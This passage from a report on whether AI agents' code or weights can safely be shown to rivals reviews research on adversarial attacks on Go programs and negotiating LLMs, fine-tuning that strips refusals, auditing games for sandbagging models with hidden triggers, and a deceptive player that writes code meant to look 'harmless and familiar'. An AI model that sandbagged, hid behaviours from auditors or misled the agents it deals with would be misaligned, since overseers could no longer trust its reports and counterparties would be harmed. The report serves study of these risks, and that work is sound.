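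In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two repairs of their own. One put a program through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and the program then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a transformer, the type behind language models, to test whether the old design had caused the weakness. In the table, "search" is the number of positions the repaired program examined before each move. KataGo is superhuman when it examines about 64 or more.

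| Repair | Search | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version** | 512 | 91% |
| **Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and repair** | 512 | 81% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and repair** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Transformer network** | 65,536 | 78% |

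The 91% came from a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones. All the other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. People find these variations easy to handle, but the programs learned to defend against particular rings, not rings in general.

The repairs made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. But a rival with a copy can train against the repaired program, and the adversaries that won 91% and 81% of their games each needed only about 5% of the computing power used to train the program they beat.

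### Language-model agents

Experiments on language models have shown a similar weakness and a way to avoid it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights OpenAI has published. In their game, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If their requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. Players average 50 points a round if both tell the truth and give every coin to whoever values it more, but 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

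After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted this. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model that the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's paid service, had much the same result. Selling access to an agent can therefore let rivals train against it.

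The same game shows why an owner should measure its own agent's payoff as well as the rival's profit. In a zero-sum game the rival's gain equals the owner's loss, but here they differ widely. Piche and colleagues trained some models to maximise the pair's total payoff, and these averaged 49.9 when playing each other. Against a greedy model they averaged 17.5, while the greedy model averaged 50.6. The greedy model earned barely more than a cooperative one would have, but it reduced its partner's payoff by almost two-thirds.

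Piche and colleagues also trained models with Advantage Alignment, a method that encourages a model to help a partner when its own recent results have been good and to hold back when they have been bad. The resulting models mostly cooperate with cooperators and punish greed. The researchers froze one of these models and trained a new opponent against it, as they had with GPT-OSS-120B. This time the opponent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned a higher reward. Like DUPOC in the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a policy is safer to disclose because a rival's best response to it is also good for the side that reveals it.

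This evidence is weaker than the proof for DUPOC because it shows only that one training method failed to find an exploit. Two of the eight training runs also produced greedy models instead of cooperative ones, and the method failed on a model from another family.

A rival can also gain from training that isn't aimed at any particular victim. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model to buy products from a fixed language-model seller. They scored the buyer by how much of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost it kept. Training raised its score from 0.013 to 0.766, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.402 in the same role. With a budget of $56 for one beauty product, the untrained buyer first offered $50 and soon agreed to pay the full $56, while the trained buyer first offered $10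 and paid $30.

The trained buyer then faced a GPT-5.4 seller it had never faced before and scored 0.408, while a GPT-5.4 buyer scored 0.182 against the same seller. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trained buyer had learned general bargaining skill instead of the quirks of its training partner. Its scores fit this conclusion, since they were about twice GPT-5.4's against both sellers. The buyer differs from the Go adversary, which wins only against programs with a particular flaw. Keeping an agent's code secret would give little protection against a buyer like this, so an owner shouldn't blame disclosure for losses to it.

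Knowing more about the other side doesn't always help an agent that hasn't been trained to use that knowledge. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave language-model negotiators information about their partner's preferences. The models understood the information and used it early in their reasoning, but they didn't reliably get better deals. They often offered what the partner wanted without asking for something valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. An owner facing an untrained agent may therefore lose less from revealing its preferences than the theory predicts. This protection is fragile, because the rival's owner can train its agent or replace it with a better one after reading the disclosure.

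### From games to more capable agents

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been an easy game in which to build an agent that nobody can exploit. Go programs play far better than people, an opponent can do little except place stones, and the programs train against opponents that are trying to beat them. A negotiating agent has to handle free-form messages and goals that are harder to state, so it probably offers a rival more to exploit. The small model's success against GPT-OSS-120B supports this, since it won with an obviously false statement.

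But a deal offers some protections that Go and robot sports lack. A purchasing agent can walk away or ask for better terms, which KataGo can't do, and a firm spending limit caps the agent's loss whatever the seller does. The robot experiments suggest that limiting the input an agent takes from its rival also helps. An agent that accepts only a price and a delivery date gives a rival fewer ways to manipulate it than one that reads the rival's arguments. In games where both sides can gain, a policy can also make cooperation the rival's best response, which isn't possible in Go.

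Go programs may also be unusually easy to exploit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They and Tseng's group point to other training methods, including some used for poker and the board game Stratego, that aim more directly at policies without exploitable weaknesses. Nobody in these experiments tried the same attack on agents trained in those ways. The results therefore don't prove that every advanced agent has an exploit that is easy to find, but they do show that strong average performance is poor evidence that an agent has none. An owner therefore needs to test for exploits directly before disclosure.

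### Changing the policy after disclosure

An owner could update its agent after disclosure, so that the rival has practised against a policy no longer in use, but many owners would find this hard. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, because retraining could introduce new faults. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manufacturer whose drones or robots run the same policy for months or years between updates. One successful attack would then work against every customer's machines.

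Updates can still help. KataGo's repair defeated the original adversary, and a rival that can't get a copy of the new version has to start again, learning only from ordinary dealings with it. Ma and colleagues attacked teams of agents while seeing only part of what was happening, and found that retraining against the attack wasn't a sufficient defence. Fine-tuning the victim, or having it switch among several policies, reduced the damage moderately. They recommend regular updates and more varied policies. This advice has limits, because the ring weakness in Go survived well over a year of updates. A rival that has found the underlying flaw in an old copy may need only a little more practice to exploit the new one.

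A rival can also exploit an agent that keeps learning by influencing what it learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), two copies of a small language model played repeated games. One copy updated its policy after every 20 rounds to improve its own score. The other, called the shaper, updated only after five sets of 20 rounds, so its training rewarded it for steering the first copy's learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and scored 1 each per round. Against an ordinary learner, the shaper scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The shaper cooperated just often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less.

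In matching pennies, which has the same payoffs as the penalty kick, two ordinary learners broke even on average. The shaper won almost every round using only a record of past moves, without seeing its opponent's weights. The experiments used one small model and games with two moves each, so they don't show how easily a rival could steer a more capable agent. But they do show that an agent isn't protected just because it can change. The rule for updating a policy is itself a policy that a rival can study. If the disclosed code includes the learning rule, the rival can run the copy forward and practise against future versions of the agent. As with the random seed in rock-paper-scissors, the owner is safer if the update depends on something the rival can't foresee, such as private training data.

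However, unforeseeable changes can defeat the purpose of disclosure. DUPOC's guarantee holds only while the disclosed program is the one running, so the rival has less reason to cooperate if the owner is free to replace it. The owner could promise to keep only the rule for returning cooperation fixed, but the rival would need a way to check that this rule had not changed.

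## Whether disclosed weights help an attacker more than a verifier

The attackers that beat KataGo and the simulated robots never read their victims' weights and only needed to play against a copy. Owners usually disclose weights because the other side wants to check how the agent will behave. But a rival that can use the weights to verify a claim about the agent, such as "it never breaks a deal it has accepted", can also use them to find something to exploit, and the owner can't tell in advance which it will do.

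An owner can offer grey-box access instead of disclosing the weights, so the useful comparison is how much the weights would add to that access for an attacker and for a verifier. Most of the studies below call grey-box access "black-box".

### One input against all inputs

Suppose a purchasing agent reads 20-word messages drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible messages. An attacker needs one message that makes the agent overpay, while a verifier wants to know that none of the 10<sup>80</sup> does.

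Testing helps the verifier less than it seems to. If a fraction p of all messages cause a failure, the chance that n random messages all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With a billion tests, this chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in a billion, so a verifier who sees every test pass can be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower than that. But if there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible messages, up to about 3 × 10<sup>71</sup> of them could still cause a failure, and an attacker can search for these instead of picking messages at random.

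The attacker can also confirm that a message works by running the agent on it. A verifier has no similar way to confirm that its search found every failure. The verifier's job is as easy as the attacker's only when the agent is bad and the verifier wants to show it, because one failure is then enough for the verifier too.

A reader can prove claims about all inputs from the code of a short program. For example, a reader can prove from DUPOC's code that no opponent will ever exploit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody can yet prove such a claim from the billions of weights in a large language model, although mathematicians can certify some properties of much smaller networks.

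### What weights add for an attacker

Weights let an attacker calculate how a small change to an input would change the output, instead of guessing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reports that this made attacks on image classifiers much stronger. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't change by tiny amounts, and some methods that only query a language model are competitive with those that use its weights. But the paper notes that weights reveal different failures, including strings that look like gibberish to people and that a search without the weights would be very unlikely to find. A purchasing agent that reads free text could have such a weakness even if its owner had tested it on thousands of realistic messages.

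By 2024, researchers had also used openly available weights to attack models whose weights were secret. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists this risk, and adds that the flaws these attacks exploit are harder to find when one can only run a closed model.

The clearest recent measurements are of attacks that remove trained behaviour. Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can try to undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a few new examples. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of tampering with 21 open-weight models and searched for the best settings for each. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the answers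 complied, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, the strongest attack scored above 0.74. The models included five versions of one model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

Developers of such defences have often claimed that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues note that when other teams tested them, the best held for several hundred. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence can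 only increase the work an attacker must do.

These results matter to the revealer for two reasons. The rival gets a capable model without the limits its developer put on it, and it can make its copy do things the original would refuse to do, perhaps including disclosing what its owner wants kept private. Nobody in these experiments tried to extract an owner's price limit, but an owner shouldn't rely on training an agent to keep one secret. Altering the copy doesn't alter the agent the owner is running, so the results don't mean that a rival can switch off the revealer's caution in a live negotiation.

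Leaving information out works better than training a model to withhold it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers removed text about biological hazards before training a model. The model was more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning as models that developers had tried to make safe after training. However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and that one attempt to apply it to an OpenAI model was ineffective. An owner can keep a single fact, such as a price limit, out of the training data and give it to the agent in a private instruction at run time.

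Weights can also show what an owner trained its agent on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. An AI investigator that used this comparison correctly identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, and did much better than investigators that could only question them. The traces were fainter after more realistic training on a subject area, and nearly absent after general training for conversation. The method recovers the subject of the training data, not its text, but the subject alone could be valuable to a competitor. If a firm fine-tuned a public model only on its steel contracts, a rival with the weights might learn that the firm is preparing to buy steel.

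### What weights add for a verifier

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that tests alone can show that a model fails but can't rule failure out, because the results depend on which inputs the tester thought of. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. A model's explanation of its own decisions is also often untrue. With the weights, an auditor can attack the model more efficiently, fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities, and study its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

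The paper gives the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who only asks questions can look for cases of flattery, but one with access to the activations can train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. A verifier needs this kind of evidence, which covers a whole class of inputs. A buyer could use the same test to check whether a selling agent represents the size of its customers before it quotes a price.

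*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit using only query access observes the behaviour people will meet and carries less risk than one with fuller access. The paper treats query access as the minimum for a useful audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Later experiments have begun to answer that question by hiding something in a model and testing which auditors find it.

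In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up such a game at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one could. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest but had odd habits or features meant to look suspicious. A blue team received all five sets of weights and had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and study their activations. In the second it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models.

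| Model | What it was | Blue team's belief that it was sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| **Oak** | Sandbagger on one task | 93% | 49% |
| **Baobab** | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| **Maple** | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| **Yew** | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than guessing. After the first phase, it recommended deploying only Cedar. The red team had trained Cedar to copy a weaker model's mistakes, so its wrong answers looked like genuine errors.

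A classifier trained to detect deception from the models' activations correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, and did better than questioning. But it also raised false alarms about honest models that overused double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust it enough to act on it. Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single correct answer to a task was enough to bring out both sandbaggers' full ability on that task. It sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew if it had found time to fine-tune on the remaining tasks.

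A hidden trigger can be as small as a change in spacing. Oak did well when its list of tools had a two-space indent and badly when it had the usual four. A selling agent could honour or break its contracts on a similar cue, and a verifier would have little reason to test for it. The game's rules also barred the red team from training its models to defeat tools that read activations, though earlier work had shown that this was possible. A dishonest revealer would not be bound by that rule. For some kinds of network, cryptographers have designed backdoors that no feasible inspection can find.

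One game with one blue team can't give reliable success rates. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes another 2025 game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, but that game had no honest decoys to confuse them. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to admit, such as a preference for Russia's interests. The investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses.

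With chat alone, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which didn't need the weights, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, and gave the investigator the results. The next two best tools also worked without the weights, and reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that needed the weights had mixed results, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the suspect models.

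| What the model learned its hidden behaviour from | How hard it was trained not to confess | Change in success rate from weight-based tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents describing the behaviour** | Less | +6.7 points |
| **Examples of the behaviour** | Less | Under 1 point either way |
| **Documents describing the behaviour** | More | −3.5 points |
| **Examples of the behaviour** | More | −3.8 points |

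Weight-based tools could make the investigator worse because they produced a lot of noise. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often produced confessions to faults it didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads. In other cases the tool identified the right subject, but the investigator failed to guess the behaviour from it.

One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everybody else normally, which was the behaviour closest to the concerns of two negotiating agents. Chat alone rarely exposed this favouritism, and no weight-based tool helped. A tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

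Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Reading the models' activations helped a second model guess the secret, but methods that only controlled the input text did better, with success rates above 90% in two of the three settings. A rival may therefore be able to learn a price limit trained into an agent without seeing its weights.

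These results concern models with narrow, planted behaviours, and the investigator in AuditBench was a fairly small model by the standards of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the tools. For now, running the model seems to give a verifier most of what it can learn about a hidden behaviour, provided the verifier can choose the inputs freely and has good tools for choosing them. The main exception is fine-tuning, which needs either the weights or an owner willing to run the training.

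Attackers and verifiers therefore both get the most from training the model and much less from reading its weights. An attacker can stop once its altered copy does what it wants, but if the model improves, a verifier still has to decide whether it had been hiding something.

### The developer's advantage

Developers have used weights to attack their own agents for years, and this usually favours the defence. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a target's weights help an attacker in a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of eleven. The researchers trained 20 target agents for 50 million time steps each, froze them, and then trained adversaries against them, as Gleave and colleagues had done with robots. Some adversaries saw only the pitch, while others also received information from inside the target at every step, such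 as its activations, the probabilities of its next actions, or its estimate of how well it was doing.

The adversaries that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the ordinary ones did after 50 million, and they were still ahead at the end. The gain was smaller on GPT-2, an early language model. There, the adversaries altered the model's activations to try to make it produce abusive text. Those that could also read the activations learned faster, but both kinds performed about equally well by the end of training. When the researchers trained agents to withstand such adversaries in a simple running task, agents that practised against the better-informed adversaries were no more robust than agents that practised against ordinary ones.

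Casper and colleagues argue that publishing such methods helps defenders more than attackers, because developers normally have the weights and attackers don't. As an exception, they cite Tesla, which had to publish the code of its Autopilot driving system in 2019 under the licences of software it had used. This made it easy for a Tencent laboratory to look for flaws. A developer that gives its weights to a rival deliberately creates the same exception.

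Once the weights are disclosed, the owner has only a head start in finding and repairing flaws, and the repaired Go programs still lost to new attacks. Like a verifier, the owner has to find every serious flaw, while the rival needs only one that remains.

The tenfold saving helps the rival most when the owner charges for practice or limits it. If the rival has to pay the owner for every practice game, or the owner cuts it off after 5 million steps, seeing the activations lets it do in 5 million steps what would otherwise take 50 million. If the rival has its own copy, it can practise without limit, and the saving only reduces its computing bill. Much of the harm from the rival having a copy therefore comes from the owner losing control over its practice.

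The football adversaries also saw the target's activations during the match, which a rival might not be able to do in a real negotiation. A rival can reproduce this by running its copy alongside the real agent, but the copy matches the agent only if it receives the same inputs. In football both sides see the same pitch, but a purchasing agent also reads its owner's private instructions, so a copy without them will predict it less well. It is therefore still worth keeping an agent's private inputs secret after its weights are out.

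### How much to show, and for how long

A permanent copy favours the attacker, because the rival can keep practising against it for years and try new attack methods as they are developed. OpenAI could withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after testers found that it flattered users too much, but it couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published the weights. Users download that model more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues. Researchers have proposed encrypting weights so that a model runs only with the owner's permission, but nobody has shown this working on the largest models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

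A supervised session gives a verifier nearly everything that current audits use. The blue team in the sandbagging game worked for 240 person-hours, and the AuditBench investigator finished each inquiry after writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes two ways to arrange such a session. The rival's inspectors can visit the owner's premises, as international inspectors visit nuclear plants, or they can send programs that run on the owner's servers without copying the model. They can first develop these programs on a mock version of the model.

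Supervision doesn't stop an inspector from remembering a flaw and exploiting it later. A Go expert, for example, learned the ring attack and then used it without a computer. But a supervised session limits how many attempts the inspector can make, and the owner can record those attempts and repair any flaws they expose.

Carefully selected activations favour the verifier more than full weights do. They are enough for a classifier that checks whether an agent registers some fact about its partner, and they don't give the rival an agent to practise against. The owner should leave private facts out of the inputs when recording activations, since these can reveal a secret that the agent denies in its answers. It should also be careful about combining weights and activations. The 2024 paper judges that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous, but that sharing the weights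 multiplied by the activations that feed into them may let the recipient reconstruct the weights. It therefore recommends a procedure for owners to object to particular requests.

If the owner chooses all the test inputs, it can avoid any that would trigger a hidden behaviour, such as the four-space indent that triggered one in Oak. If the rival chooses them all, it can look for an exploit while appearing to run an audit. As one compromise, the rival could name the kinds of situation it cares about, and a random draw that neither side controls could pick the cases. The draw could still miss an unusual trigger.

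Disclosing a retired model tends to help an attacker more than a verifier, even though it looks safer than disclosing the current one. The verifier learns little about the current model, because a single round of retraining could have changed how it treats partners. An attacker who finds a flaw in the retired model can try to exploit it in the current one. Flaws can survive updates, as those in the Go program KataGo did, and a failed attempt may lose the attacker only one deal.

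The verifier can partly close this gap if it can also run the current agent. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding how two versions of a model behave differently. A method in which a language model describes the differences did about as well as one that uses the networks' internal features. A verifier that trusts an old version could therefore look for changes without the current weights. An owner who wants to offer the old weights for inspection would do better to make them available in a supervised session where the verifier can also query the current agent.

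## When one side reads code better than the other

Two agents can show each other their entire programs and still make an unequal exchange, because one may understand far more of what it receives. A large firm's agent might find every weakness in a small supplier's 200-line program within minutes, while the supplier's agent can't make sense of the firm's two million lines. Only the firm can then predict what the other's agent will do.

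### Unequal proof limits

DUPOC defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Its limit on proof length measures how well it can read code, so it gives a precise way to study differences in reading ability. Critch and colleagues call the more trusting reverse CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". The table shows how both do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before.

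| Program | Its proof limit | Opponent | Program gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CUPOD** | 10 characters | Always defects | 0 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 1 billion characters | Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| **DUPOC** | Too small for any proof | Always cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| **DUPOC** | Large | Always cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| **DUPOC** | Too small for any proof | DUPOC with a large limit | 1 | 1 |
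| **DUPOC** | Large | DUPOC with a different large limit | 2 | 2 |

No proof fits in ten characters, even about a program that always defects, so the CUPOD with the small limit cooperates and gets 0. An agent that reads code poorly therefore has to choose between cooperating blindly, which risks getting 0, and defecting, which gives up the 2 it could have got from a cooperative opponent.

The stronger side can lose from this too. When a DUPOC with a tiny limit meets one with a large limit, the small one can't verify the large one and defects. The large one then has no true proof of cooperation to find, so it also defects. Both get 1, which is 1 less than the stronger side could have had, so the stronger side has a reason to make itself easier to read.

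The two programs' limits on proof length don't have to be equal. Critch proved that two programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if both limits are above some threshold. This holds even if different people wrote the programs. Each program's limit must also be higher when its opponent's code is longer, but in a proof system designed for easy checking, it has to grow only slightly faster than the length of the code. The supplier could therefore deal with the firm if it could run with a limit high enough for two million lines, or if the firm sent it something shorter.

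Extra computing power alone lets a program find only slightly longer proofs. Critch and colleagues have their programs try strings in alphabetical order, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If there are 100 possible symbols, a program with a million times as much computing power can search proofs only three characters longer. To read code much better than its rival, a program therefore needs a better way to choose which proofs to try.

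Equal limits don't guarantee equal results either. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when DUPOC meets a CUPOD with the same limit, DUPOC always defects and CUPOD always cooperates, so DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD. The proof system treats the two actions alike, so the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

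A CUPOD with a much larger limit would escape this, because a long enough proof can establish that DUPOC's finite search fails. But proving that a search fails can take a longer proof than any the search itself covers. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that looks for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be false, so it finds none and defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same limit, the program would find a proof that it defects, which is a contradiction. Predicting what an agent does when its search fails can therefore take a larger limit than the agent has, and two agents with equal limits may be unable to predict this about each other.

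### Who gains from the exchange

Both sides can gain even if only the stronger one reads the other's code. In the trust game described earlier, Alice simulated the company's assistant, and both did better because her lack of trust was the only obstacle. A weaker agent in the assistant's position can let a stronger one read its code if its policy has no serious flaw and contains no secret, such as a price limit. Otherwise the stronger agent gains at the weaker one's expense.

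If only the weaker side reads the other's code, usually neither side gains much. The weaker side can't tell whether the code will cooperate, so it has no more reason to cooperate itself. DUPOC treats code it can't analyse, which Critch and colleagues call "spaghetti code", like code that defects. The stronger side risks little from this particular reader, but the weaker side may later buy a better reader or pass the file to someone who reads better, so the stronger side's exposure depends on the best reader who ever gets the file.

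If both sides read each other's code, the side that finds more flaws gains more. Suppose a deal is worth 20 to each side, and each program has ten flaws. Exploiting a flaw takes 5 from the program's owner and gives 5 to the rival. The side that reads code better finds eight flaws in its rival's program, and the other side finds two.

| | Deal | Gains from the other's flaws | Loses from its own flaws | Total |
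|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger reader** | 20 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Weaker reader** | 20 | 10 | 40 | −10 |

The two sides together gain 40, but the weaker one should refuse. It also can't fix its flaws beforehand, because it doesn't know about the ones that would hurt it most.

Even experts can miss a flaw in a very short program. Critch and colleagues describe a program that tries to protect itself by defecting if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". In an exercise marked easy, they state that it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues showed that this is wrong. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true whenever the program itself defects. A proof that the program will defect is therefore enough to make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists if the limit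 on the program's proof search is large enough. The program then scores 3 and its cooperative opponent scores 0, even though the opponent's owner could have read the code and agreed with the published answer.

### What language models can read

A language model can now read another agent's code, which used to require a person or a specially written program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a method in which a language model reads the other agent's program, writes a program that responds to it as well as possible, and revises that program using scores and error reports from test runs. The experiments covered coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but a rival could use the same procedure to look for exploits.

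Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to find the correct answers. They also tested two altered versions of the code. In one, they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often reveal the strategy. In the other, they replaced every name in the program with a meaningless string. These are some of the scores when the models reasoned before answering.

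| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Scrambling the names hurt the weaker readers more. The gap between o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and the small Qwen model grew from 12.5 points to 18.6. An owner who scrambles names to protect its code from a strong rival therefore mostly keeps weaker partners from checking it. This doesn't apply to cryptographic obfuscation, which hides much more than names.

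Reasoning before answering can also help a model read code. Mistral Small got 40.2% of the original programs right when it had to answer immediately, about half its score when it could reason first. Models did worse on the 85 strategies that make random choices.

A verifier should be cautious about these scores. Even o4-mini got about one program in eight wrong, and the test used only one friendly opponent. The strategies also came from a public library, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that writing about such strategies in the training data may have influenced the models. But a rival can now use better models than those tested, so an owner should treat the scores as a minimum for what a rival can understand.

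### Ten rounds of exchanging code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. Both players used the same model, Kimi K2, so the experiment doesn't compare strong readers with weak ones. In each of ten rounds, the players saw each other's previous programs and the results so far, then wrote new programs to play a ten-step game. The programs could also read each other's current code as they ran.

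The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers gave each player one of three objectives. Some had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the other player. The rest were allowed to mislead the other player and were told that it would see their code.

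The deceptive players didn't do much better than their opponents. All three kinds did best against cooperative players, who lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. A second model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs. Cooperative players mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, while deceptive players made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to write misleading programs with any frequency. From the second round on, only 9.9% of the new programs had no clear link to the opponent's previous one.

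The players soon stopped writing programs that analysed the opponent's code during the game. They read the code between rounds and wrote a response into their next program. A rival can therefore do all its reading before the interaction starts, and the agent's owner won't see any sign of this in the rival's program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kinds of player would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Coin Game, players that maximised their own score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive players could dominate, depending on the starting mix. The two researchers suggest this is because good cooperative strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma are simple to write.

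In a separate test, another model, DeepSeek-V3, was asked to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code looks similar to their own. Two copies of the model did this without agreeing on any text, and their programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. This approach is far less fragile than Tennenholtz's copy-matching program.

### Finding flaws in disclosed code

Predicting how a program treats a friendly partner is different from finding a situation in which it fails. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how often models find such flaws, but one deceptive player in the Coin Game shows how a model can use them. It read the program of an opponent that was trying to maximise its own score, and noted that the program always moved greedily towards a coin, used no randomness, ignored past moves, and checked only a meaningless detail of the other side's code. It concluded that it could predict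 every step. Its next program copied the opponent's rule, used the copy to simulate the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves, and chose the move that left it furthest ahead.

An owner can look for such flaws before disclosure by giving its code to the strongest model available and asking for a program that beats it. This is cheap, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on all their experiments. The owner should then run the winning program, because the model may be wrong about a flaw. Repeating the search with a model like the other side's gives a rough idea of how unequal the exchange would be. If the strong model finds eight flaws and the weak one finds two, the owner is relying on the other side to miss most of the flaws.

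### Code that misleads its reader

To hide what it was doing, the same deceptive player also told the model that would write the program to reuse the opponent's functions so that the code would look "harmless and familiar". It asked for an unused function that looked like a simple greedy rule, a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule, and vague names for the parts that did the simulation.

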